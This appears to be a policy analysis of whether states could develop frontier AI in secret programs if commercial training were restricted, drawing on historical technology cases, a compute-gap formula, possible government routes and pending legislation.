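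The CIA and the Air Force recovered their first satellite photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. By 1967 their Corona satellites could show objects about 1.8 meters across, and no commercial satellite matched that until 1999, 32 years later. The Soviet Union had its own spy satellites by 1962, so the United States led its rival by about two years. The commercial gap was partly legal, because Washington didn't let American companies sell such sharp images until the 1990s. A state can stay ahead by holding back its own companies, as a ban on commercial AI training would do.

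### Chips after the government stopped being the main customer

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit sold in the country, $4 million worth. By 1968 it was buying $115 million worth, but that was only 37% of the market, according to History of Computer Communications. Sales to computer makers and other companies had grown faster.

The military wanted smaller electronics throughout the 1950s but paid for the wrong designs. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) describes separate Army, Navy and Air Force programs, including a $26 million Army one, none of which suited the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit in 1958 without government funding. The government then became an important customer. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided not to use the new circuits in its main line of computers, while NASA and the Air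 Force ordered them for the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II missile. The Apollo computer alone used 200,000, at $20–30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*.

As the commercial market grew, chipmakers lost interest in military work. The armed forces wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, placed unpredictable orders, and expected the same part to remain available for the life of a weapon. The military's share of US semiconductor sales dropped from 50% in 1960 to 10% in 1979, and the chips in military systems fell behind the best commercial ones.

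The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program in 1979. Its cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The contractors met the first goal, chips five times better than the best in any laboratory in 1979. But by 1988 only one system, the F-111D jet, was getting them, because the managers of weapons programs didn't want to risk new and expensive parts. The Pentagon also restricted commercial use of the chips for fear that the Soviet Union would copy them, and the restrictions discouraged some companies. Intel, which refused to take part, was about to release a processor with 1-micron features, finer than the 1.25-micron features of the first VHSIC chips.

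The VHSIC program was still slightly ahead in the laboratory, but the military had trouble getting the chips into use. IBM produced a working chip in May 1988 under the program's second phase, which called for 0.5-micron features, and General Electric's similar private program was about a year behind.

Opinions of VHSIC differed from the start. In 1985 the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, advised against another $62.2 million in subsidies for putting the chips into weapons, but Congress increased the program's funding. The program office's final report, *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), claimed ten years of success and steady progress in getting the technology into both weapons and industry. Blessing's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) concludes that the program produced no major advances but did push chipmakers toward long-term research.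 Blessing's judgment is probably more reliable, since the program office had an obvious reason to be generous about its own work.

The Pentagon never regained its position. From 2004 it relied on IBM as its only secure chip manufacturer, and IBM later sold its factories to GlobalFoundries. In 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up on chips more advanced than 12 nanometers, which left the Pentagon without guaranteed access to the most advanced chips. TSMC has since brought four newer generations into mass production. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Intel $3 billion to build a secure supply of advanced chips.

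### Soviet computers and Strategic Computing

In the late 1960s the Soviet leadership decided to copy IBM's System/360, which had reached customers in 1965. The first copies came out around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet designers had been closer with their own BESM-6, from 1967, which had about a third of the speed of the fastest American machine of 1964.

Copying IBM computers was a defensible decision because it gave Soviet users a large library of software written for them. But it tied engineers to designs that were outdated by the time they finished the copies. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable parts in quantity. Original designs would have depended on the same factories, so copying may explain less of the lag than critics claim.

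DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on the American Strategic Computing Initiative, an attempt to advance AI that was partly a response to a Japanese computing project. It planned a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 km/h but had trouble with shadows and rough ground, and DARPA soon cut much of the program's AI work. A car first completed a long desert course by itself in 2005, in a DARPA contest.

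Universities and companies did most of this work in the open, so the case is better evidence about government direction than about secrecy. The methods and computers of the 1980s weren't good enough, and better management wouldn't have changed that. A state AI program today would have an easier task because it would be copying something that already works.

### What separates the leads from the lags

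The table compares the cases on five conditions that might favor a state program. For chips, it describes the market after about 1970.

| Case | Result | State is main buyer | State pays most of the experts | Little need for mass production or use | Few outsiders on the problem | One device is the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 4 years ahead | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Public-key cryptography | up to 6 years ahead | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
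| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 years ahead | no | yes, apart from IBM's | yes | yes | no |
| Stealth aircraft | over 30 years ahead | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Spy satellites | 32 years ahead of companies | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clipper chip | flaw found within a year | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Chips | several generations behind | no | no | no | no | no |
| Soviet computers | about 7 years behind | yes | yes | no | no | no |
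| Strategic Computing | missed its main goals | partly | partly | yes | no | no |

Of these conditions, only the number of outsiders matches the result in every case. The Soviet state bought all the computers and employed all the engineers in the country, but it still trailed because IBM was outside its control. The sample is a few famous cases, and some of the yes-or-no answers are debatable. The conditions also overlap, since a state that hires most of the experts leaves few outsiders.

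Several American and Chinese companies are working on frontier AI, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The labs already keep most of their methods secret, yet rivals catch up quickly, much as MIT researchers matched GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography without knowing about it. A secret government program would probably have the same trouble keeping a lead.

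If the United States and China both banned their companies from developing frontier AI, a secret government program would have few competitors and wouldn't need to be fast. Even a program that needed three years to pass the existing frontier could succeed, because the frontier would have stopped moving. If only one country imposed a ban, its secret program would still have to compete with foreign labs.

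Governments are also minor customers for AI. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million per lab, a small fraction of what the labs spend. If a ban applied only to training, companies would still buy most of the world's accelerators to run existing models. A state would be the main buyer of new frontier models but not of the chips they need, which was roughly the Pentagon's position in the chip market of the 1970s. This matters less if the government can give its own orders priority.

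The commercial labs employ most of the AI experts. A ban might push some of them into government work, as the war pushed physicists in the 1940s, but many of those physicists joined because they feared a German bomb.

A state needs to train a model only once, and copies cost almost nothing, so in this respect a model is more like a cipher than a computer. But training depends on chips that are cheap and fast because companies buy millions of them. Commercial models also improve with feedback from hundreds of millions of users, which a secret model wouldn't have.

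Unlike the atomic bomb, a frontier model isn't a single device with a fixed specification. The bomb of 1945 still worked in 1949, but a model that leads today may be ordinary within a year. A state with one narrow aim, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, could achieve it without leading in everything else. And if one model could take over most AI research, the first program to build it might get far ahead of the others, which would make AI more like the bomb.

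Companies took part in every lead in the table except public-key cryptography. DuPont, IBM and Lockheed worked secretly for or with the government, while Cocks needed little more than pen and paper. Training a frontier model is much closer to running Hanford than to Cocks's work, so the record is better evidence that governments could build frontier AI in secret with the commercial labs than without them.

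### Programs that stayed secret

Governments have more reason to disclose successes than failures, and they can keep failed programs classified, so this list may make secret research look more successful than it was. In 2005 the United States canceled the main part of a new generation of spy satellites after spending billions of dollars, and most of the story came out through the press two years later. Many smaller failures may still be unknown outside government.

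Successes also stay hidden, sometimes for decades. GCHQ waited 27 years to reveal Ellis's discovery, and Ellis writes that agencies disclose such work only when secrecy has no further benefit. An important lead from 2005 could therefore still be secret. Schneier says it is unclear whether the NSA had public-key cryptography before the British told the agency about it.

The two biases probably affect different kinds of work differently. A handful of mathematicians can keep an idea secret for 20 years, so the public record probably understates secret leads in methods. Large construction projects have budgets, contractors and auditors, which makes both success and failure harder to hide. An agency could therefore secretly be ahead on an AI training method, but it could hardly hide a frontier-scale cluster.

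### The Manhattan Project analogy

In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Some people use the nuclear comparison to argue for a crash program to build advanced AI, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. Others look to nuclear treaties and inspections for ways to control it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) identifies 43 scholarly works that draw such lessons.

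Critics usually object that AI, unlike a bomb, has many uses. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, in AI Frontiers, makes this case against copying the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025), the latter formerly the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, apply it to the crash program. They argue that a country gains most by spreading AI through its economy, which secrecy would prevent, and that secret military development would destroy public trust. They also think a race to build power plants and data centers would favor China, and that attempts to keep the knowledge secret would probably fail.

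They prefer the Apollo program, which was public and civilian. But Apollo had one goal and a clear end point, while their plan has seven parts, including health care, energy and education, so it looks more like a national industrial policy.

Gibbons agrees that nuclear weapons and frontier AI both put enormous responsibility in the hands of a few people, presidents in one case and company heads in the other. But she thinks the analogy is wrong in other ways, and that the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

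These criticisms are stronger against a Manhattan Project meant as a national strategy than against one meant to build a single model. A government that restricted commercial AI would already have given up some of the economic benefits, and a secret program might only need to match a foreign rival. Knowing whether AI is a general-purpose technology does little to help us judge whether a state could train it.

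Defenders of the Manhattan Project analogy point to a shared bottleneck. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can produce, and a frontier model requires a huge cluster of advanced chips. Both are expensive and hard to hide. But the US government built and owned the Manhattan Project's plants, while companies own most of today's AI chips. To run a similar project itself, the government would first have to buy, borrow or seize a large share of those chips.

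## Ways a state could reach the frontier, and how far behind it would arrive

The frontier would keep advancing while a government tried to build a frontier model. The government's arrival gap is how far behind the frontier it would be when it finished.

### The arrival gap

Measured in training compute, the gap depends on three numbers:

gap = g^L / b

Here g is the factor by which the compute of frontier training runs grows each year. L is the number of years between fixing the program's hardware and finishing its model. The program's planned compute, divided by that of the largest run on the day it fixes its hardware, is b. A program that plans to match the existing frontier has b = 1. With g = 5, the trend since 2020, and L = 2:

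gap = 5^2 / 1 = 25

If a state planned a training run as large as the largest that existed when its program started, its finished model would have a twenty-fifth of the frontier's training compute. To match the frontier by the time it finished, the program would have to plan a run 25 times as large.

A budget large enough to double b halves the gap, and so does finishing about five months sooner. A program can save some of that time by settling its site and power first and choosing its chips as late as suppliers allow.

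| Years to finish (L) | Gap if g = 5 | Gap if g = 3.3 | Gap if g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 125 | 36 | 8 |

The middle rate is the growth rate of the largest single site, whose computing power has doubled every seven months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP to train and thinks a run of 2×10^29 is possible by 2030, which implies a similar rate of about 3.7-fold a year. Nobody outside the labs knows which rate holds now.

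The labs may also slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed at the end of November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. A six-week delay at every lab would shrink the gap by about 17% at g = 5. Amodei also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. One 90-day pause would cut the gap by a third, but only if foreign labs also observed it.

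A compute gap is different from a capability gap. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, which came two generations earlier. That is about a 100-fold increase per generation, so a 25-fold gap is about 0.7 of a generation.

A team's methods can make the real gap larger or smaller. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, an eightfold drop over two years. A team still using its starting methods after two years would be behind by the equivalent of 25 × 8 = 200 times the compute. A team that kept up with published methods would recover much of that.

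### A new state laboratory

On this route, the government would first secure money from Congress and a site, then build a cluster, hire several hundred staff, and practice on smaller models before the main training run. The legal part is easy because Congress can fund a new laboratory without any company's consent, and the Department of Energy already owns several.

Time is the problem. A secure gigawatt cluster would take about 21 months at best and probably three years. With another three to six months for training, L is 2 to 3.5 years and the gap is 25 to 280 at g = 5. A two-month run on that cluster, at the efficiency estimated for xAI's, would reach:

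1.2×10^6 × 10^15 × 0.565 × 5.2×10^6 ≈ 3.5×10^27 FLOP

That is seven times Grok 4's training compute. If the program finished in 2030 and the frontier had reached Belfield's figure of 2×10^29 FLOP, the frontier model would have used about 57 times as much training compute as the state's. Extending the state's run to nine months would reduce the gap to about 12 times.

A new laboratory would also have to keep paying for larger clusters. If it reached the frontier with one cluster, it would fall behind again unless it got a larger one soon afterward.

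### Starting from open-weight models

A state team could instead download the best open-weight model, check it for hidden behavior, and continue training it on its own data and graded tasks. It could repeat this whenever a better model came out. The model's license often allows almost any use, and the team could work on an existing or rented machine.

The best open models are about four months behind the closed ones. If a state team started from an open model and spent six to twelve months on its own work, it would finish 10 to 16 months behind, minus any ground its own training made up. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built on open models to come within a few points of a leading private model on several tests.

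The team would depend on open models released by others. A ban that stopped the labs would also stop new open models, leaving the team with a good copy of the last one and nothing newer. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a US agency may not want one at the center of a classified system because hidden behavior is hard to rule out.

### A consortium under government direction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described this route in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

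Belfield proposes a slower version that includes American allies. It would begin with an agreed pilot project, raise investment as the pilot showed results, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

The government could do most of this with contracts. The Defense Production Act also lets it sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Genesis Mission, with its industry pledges, is a loose precedent.

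Berg and Ho estimated that pooling would multiply the computing power behind the largest project by four or five, so b is about 4.5. The years of negotiation don't count toward L, because the members would keep training until they joined. If they then needed 9 to 15 months to connect their sites, agree on methods and finish a run, the gap at g = 5 would be between 0.7 and 1.7, where a gap below 1 means the consortium would be ahead.

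Rivalry could spoil this. The companies would have to share methods they now hide from each other and take chips away from paying customers.

### A secure site run by a contractor

A government could hire one lab to build the model at a guarded site. Aschenbrenner compares this relationship to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The steps are to choose the lab, sign a contract, convert part of an existing campus, get security clearances for the staff, and train the model. Ordinary procurement law is enough, and other transaction agreements (OTAs) could speed up the signing.

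Converting a campus might take six to twelve months and training another three to six. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5), the finished model would be behind the frontier by a factor of 3 to 11 in compute. The lab would bring its own methods, so it should trail the frontier in capability by less than a new team would.

The government would have to pick one company over its rivals, and Congress would have to fund the project. The project would also lose some of the lab's researchers because of clearance rules and the move to a guarded site.

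### Compulsion and nationalization

The Defense Production Act is the main tool for compelling companies. According to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the government regularly issues priority orders under the act, but the act's wider powers to compel contracts and allocate supplies are largely untested. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

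It's unclear whether the Defense Production Act lets the government order a company to train a new frontier model. By default, a company may reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, and courts are skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. But the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, which the government could say covers training. A company would probably comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and ask a court within days to block the order.

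In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic to obtain Claude without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week and turned to the supply-chain-risk designation and a government-wide ban. Hegseth was asking for an existing model on new terms, which is a much smaller demand than asking for a new model.

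Broad use of the act has opponents on both sides of politics. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed it as a tool "to extort American companies" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that it has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. The act was due to expire in September 2026, but President Trump invoked it in late October to fund fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*), so Congress has presumably renewed it. Democrats will control Congress from January and could demand limits at the next renewal.

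None of these powers transfers ownership. The original 1950 act let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but the law covers goods, and it is unclear whether a trained model would qualify. A takeover can be quick when the authority is clear. President Wilson used a 1916 law to take control of the railroads in December 1917, and the companies got them back in 1920.

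The Constitution also requires fair payment for property the government takes. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, more than the US defense budget. Buying Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't give the government most of the chips they use, because they rent them, so it would also have to take over the leases or the cloud companies' sites. Google and SpaceXAI, by contrast, own large clusters.

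If the staff stayed and a training run continued, the program could finish within six months, with a gap of at most about 2. But the government can't force researchers to stay, and a lab whose best people quit in protest would be worth much less.

### Which routes are independent of the labs

| Route | Time to a finished model | Gap if g = 5 | Gap if g = 3.3 | What it needs from the labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
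| New state laboratory | 2–3.5 years | 25–280 | 11–65 | some experienced staff |
| Open-weight start | 10–16 months, including the models' lag | 4–9 | 3–5 | their released models |
| Consortium | 9–15 months after pooling | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–1 | nearly everything |
| Contractor-run secure site | 9–18 months | 3–11 | 2–6 | one lab's staff and methods |
| Compulsion or nationalization | up to 6 months | 1–2 | 1–2 | one whole lab and its machines |

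The times are rough guesses from the build and staffing estimates above. Every row except the consortium's assumes b = 1. The open-weight row converts time behind into compute using the same growth rates, which is the roughest calculation in the table.

Building a new laboratory is the only route that comes close to independence from the commercial labs, and it is the slowest. A team that starts from an open-weight model can work without any company's consent, but only after a company has trained the model. Consortiums, contractors and takeovers are fast because they put the labs' people, methods and machines under government direction. A government that chose one of these three routes would have frontier AI without a commercial market, but it would still need what the commercial labs had built.

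### Partial public ownership

In 2026 American politicians began to discuss having the government own part of the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders called for it to hold 50% of the large ones. In June Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading company give the government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

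In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke value 5% of six companies at about $800 billion. Around the start of October, Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about the government taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no ownership talks with the administration as of July.

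The Trump administration has already announced 43 similar deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth about $30 billion in all, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Analysts told Mint that many of the arrangements rest on untested legal authority. The largest chip deal gave the government 9.9% of Intel but no board seat.

A small stake in the AI companies would bring the state money but no ability to train a model. *Why we need a TVA for AI* (Kim) mentions proposals for non-voting public shares and for "golden shares" that carry a veto when public safety is at risk, which could stop a model but not produce one. Sanders's 50% stake might give the state real control if the shares carried votes. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) calls for full nationalization. Even a passive stake could change policy,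 though, because a government holding $800 billion of AI shares would lose money by restricting the companies.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit sharing, which he calls "soft". He says either would leave officials deciding which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and that competition makes those decisions better. He would address the risks with broad taxes and general regulation instead.

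As with a forced merger of Chinese labs, the loss of competition would matter more in a permanent takeover than in a single training run.

### Who expects a government project

Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. He thinks the government will respond late and clumsily but then move very fast, as it did with Covid-19. He thinks foreign espionage is a likely trigger, because he doubts that private companies can protect their models from a determined state. No such project is publicly known as of early December 2026, though his prediction runs to the end of 2028.

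Other analysts use "soft nationalization" more broadly than Thierer and expect it to happen gradually. As its worries grew, the government would add contracts, inspectors inside the labs, approval of large training runs and perhaps board seats. It would take full ownership only as a last resort, because the companies are enormous and their labs are closely tied to the rest of their business. Events in 2026 fit this view better. The government has signed contracts, blacklisted a supplier, discussed ownership stakes and accepted a voluntary accord on outside audits, but it has not taken over any lab.

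The only structured forecast comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy workshop that Laye described. The institute published it around May 2025 as *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. The forecast concerns AIR-10, the first AI system to speed up research on AI methods tenfold. In principle, a test would compare teams working for ten weeks without recent AI with teams working for one week with the system, and judges would rate the results without knowing which kind of team produced them.

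A project counted as government-led only if the US government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the final model. A law that only let officials block training, as Amodei now suggests, would not make a project government-led. Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build AIR-10 by the end of 2035.

| Scenario | Average forecast | Definition |
|---|---|---|
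| Government-led consortium | 14% | the government coordinates two or more labs, public or private |
| Private contractor | 9% | one company agrees to build the system under contract |
| Government laboratory | 4% | one government laboratory does the whole project |
| Nationalization | 4% | a company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | the government forces one company to build the system |
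| Any government-led project | 34% | the sum of the above |

The institute invited 26 people, and 11 took part in a three-hour online session. The five policy experts, whose experience included the Pentagon, the CIA and a national laboratory, gave an average estimate of 40%, and the six forecasters gave an average of 28%. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it.

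During the session, participants saw data on 35 past American technologies. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the notable AI models. Weighting all five groups of technologies equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led project. Eight participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but most moved only slightly.

Participants who favored the consortium said the government wouldn't want to pick a winner. One added that a consortium might need only coordination, not a large appropriation. Several thought AIR-10 could arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had acted.

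Eleven people are a small sample, and there is little evidence on how accurate such methods are over a decade. The question also excludes a government that acquires the system after a company builds it, or that builds a stronger one later. Since the workshop, the labs have begun asking for government limits, which makes a larger state role easier to imagine. But AI has taken over more of the labs' research, which leaves less time to set up a project before AIR-10 arrives.

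Four participants doubted that a government laboratory could catch up with the companies in time. One suggested that the government could get around this by banning private AGI research and hiring the people who lost their jobs. Part of the 4% for a government laboratory therefore depends on staff from the companies.

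## How credible is the claim that restricted AI would move into classified programs

The claim that a ban would push AI development into secret programs has four steps:

1. A treaty or law limits frontier AI development by companies.
2. States still want frontier AI.
3. States can build it in secret.
4. So the limit hides the work instead of stopping it.

The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* makes the most direct argument that restricted AI would move into classified programs. Politicians more often hear a simpler version, that the United States would slow down while China continued, which the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes as one of the main arguments against broad restrictions. PauseAI disputes the claim because it thinks inspectors could find large projects. Sanders answers that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on a nuclear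 treaty.

There is good evidence for the second step. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A year earlier, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI (U.S. Senate, *To require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025).

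Arms treaties have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its program to tens of thousands of employees. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union did have inspections, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. A frontier cluster is large and hard to move, so it would probably be easier to detect, like a missile base, while further training of an existing model would be easier to hide, like work in a germ laboratory.

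The rest depends mostly on the third step, whether states are able to build a secret program. Even if they are, the fourth step follows only if that program is about as large and fast as the work the limit stopped.

### How a restriction would help a secret program

A restriction would help a government program most by stopping the frontier from advancing. If companies everywhere stopped advancing it, the growth factor g in the arrival-gap formula would be 1, and a program planning a run as large as the biggest existing one would match the frontier whether it took one year or five.

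Suppose the restriction began in January 2027, and that training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 in July 2025. The largest run would then be about:

5×10^26 × 5^1.5 ≈ 5.6×10^27 FLOP

A secure gigawatt cluster could repeat that run in about three months. The new state laboratory could therefore match the frontier if the frontier were frozen, although it would arrive 25 to 280 times behind one that kept moving.

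A government could match the frozen frontier sooner by keeping a copy of an existing model, as Los Alamos does with o3. To go beyond existing models, it could train for nine months on the gigawatt cluster, using about three times the compute of the frozen frontier. Keeping up the old pace of fivefold growth a year would be much harder. One more year of it would mean a run of 2.8×10^28 FLOP, which would take about 5 GW to finish in three months. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $220 billion, close to what Apollo's peak share of GDP would equal today.

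A restriction would also free up chips and staff. If OpenAI and Anthropic use half their computing for research and training, a ban would free about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, based on their capacity at the end of 2025. That is more than the gigawatt cluster needs. Renting that many for a year would cost about $25 billion. But the companies would probably use many of these chips to serve customers, and the government would have to outbid them for the rest. Many of the labs' researchers would also be available, though some couldn't or wouldn't join a government project.

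A program with one model and a few thousand users could also do without most of the computing capacity that companies need to serve customers. The earlier estimate of $15–30 billion a year to match one lab already leaves that capacity out. The saving shrinks if the government wants to run thousands of copies of the model to do research or search for software flaws.

### How a restriction would hurt it

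Customers pay for most of the chips, and chipmakers build factories because they expect more customers. A ban only on frontier training would remove just part of that demand, since the five leading labs' spending on research and training equals roughly 9 to 17% of the four biggest spenders' capital spending. The larger loss would come later, if customers spent less because models had stopped improving. That loss would hardly affect a first government cluster, which could use existing chips, but later clusters would need newer ones.

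Large clusters are also visible, though outsiders often can't tell who is using them. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see frontier projects now because training takes many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. Belfield adds that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

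He suggests giving every advanced chip an identity number, recording each sale and auditing chips at random. Auditors could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be being used for an unreported training run. He concedes that this approach would be much less effective if better algorithms or training across many sites made large clusters unnecessary.

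A secret team would probably improve its methods more slowly because it would lack competitors, published research and feedback from millions of users. Better methods bring an eightfold gain in two years at the pace Epoch AI estimates, and a team that improved half as fast would gain 2.8-fold. That would still put the team ahead if the frontier were frozen, but if foreign labs continued, it would fall further behind them each year.

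### A restriction on companies only

In this case, governments may still build any cluster they like, and the gap depends on which companies stop. The table uses the routes from the previous section, fivefold growth wherever companies continue, and a program that plans to match the largest run as of the day the program starts.

| Who stops | Gap for a contractor-run site (9–18 months) | Gap for a new state laboratory (2–3.5 years) |
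|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3–11 | 25–280 |
| American companies only | 2–7 | 15–160 |
| Companies everywhere | 1 | 1 |

The middle row measures the gap behind Chinese labs and assumes they start four months behind the American ones. Its upper figures are too high, because China doesn't have the chips for fivefold growth. If China's computing capacity kept growing by 146% a year, after three years a tenth of it could do a nine-month run of about 5×10^28 FLOP. That is nine times the frozen American frontier, so the new laboratory would still be well behind the Chinese labs.

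The claim that restricted AI would move into classified programs is strongest when every country restricts its companies but not its own government. A government acting alone would have to use the fast routes to frontier AI, which depend on the commercial labs.

### A restriction on chips and large clusters, whoever owns them

Here the frontier is also frozen, but a government that cheats can use only as many chips as it can hide. That lowers b, the size of its run compared with the largest existing one. At the efficiency estimated for xAI's cluster, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in nine months:

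b = 1.3×10^27 / 5.6×10^27 ≈ 0.24, so the gap is 1 / 0.24 ≈ 4

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Gap | Time to close it with better methods | At half that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 42 | 3½ years | 7 years |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1½ years | almost 3 years |

The last two columns assume that better methods can replace compute at Epoch AI's rate, which few teams have tested with such a small cluster. They also assume that the team starts from scratch. A team with a copy of a frontier model would start at the frontier and could keep training the model, though its hidden chips would limit how far it got.

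A limit on chips would therefore slow a cheating state by years but not stop it permanently. Any secret work would also be much smaller than the work the limit stopped, so the claim that the work would simply be hidden is wrong in this case.

### Whether the proposed restrictions exempt governments

The best-known American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. El Capitan could reach 10^25 operations in under five days at xAI's efficiency, and Lux in about three weeks.

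In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. They don't mention an exemption for military or classified work, or a rule that covers federal agencies. Without such a rule, the ban might not apply to those agencies, because American courts normally presume that "person" in a law doesn't include the federal government. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in 2019. "Entity" is broader, so whether the ban covers federal agencies would depend on how the bill defines that word.

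Other parts of the proposal are clearly written for companies. Stan reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter after the pause. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, violators could lose permission to operate and forfeit assets. Neither penalty would work well against a federal agency.

Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear weapons. Taken literally, the ban could cover a model that Los Alamos trained for its own weapons work, so the weapons laboratories would almost certainly ask for an exemption.

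| Measure | What it limits | Government work |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | superintelligence and systems above 10^25 operations | no exemption in the sponsors' summary, but coverage is unclear |
| Data center moratorium bill (March 2026) | construction of new data centers | title doesn't distinguish between owners |
| Hawley bill (September 2025) | untested advanced AI in interstate or foreign commerce | probably leaves out models that agencies build for themselves |
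| Kill-switch bill (July 2026) | developers of the most powerful systems | announcement doesn't address it |
| EU AI Act | AI systems and general-purpose models | exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes |

The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) comes closest to limiting clusters regardless of who owns them. Existing data centers would remain, so a government could still take one over.

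Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would put its testing program in the Department of Energy, which also owns the national laboratories' supercomputers. The department would have to propose ways to oversee advanced AI, "including potential nationalization", according to Congress Docket. Under a separate bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, the Homeland Security secretary could order a dangerous system to slow or shut down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The secretary answers to the president, who would also control a classified program.

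Exemptions are also normal outside the United States. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, doesn't require governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Barnett and Scher favor an international halt that would cover all frontier development, but no government has proposed a text for it.

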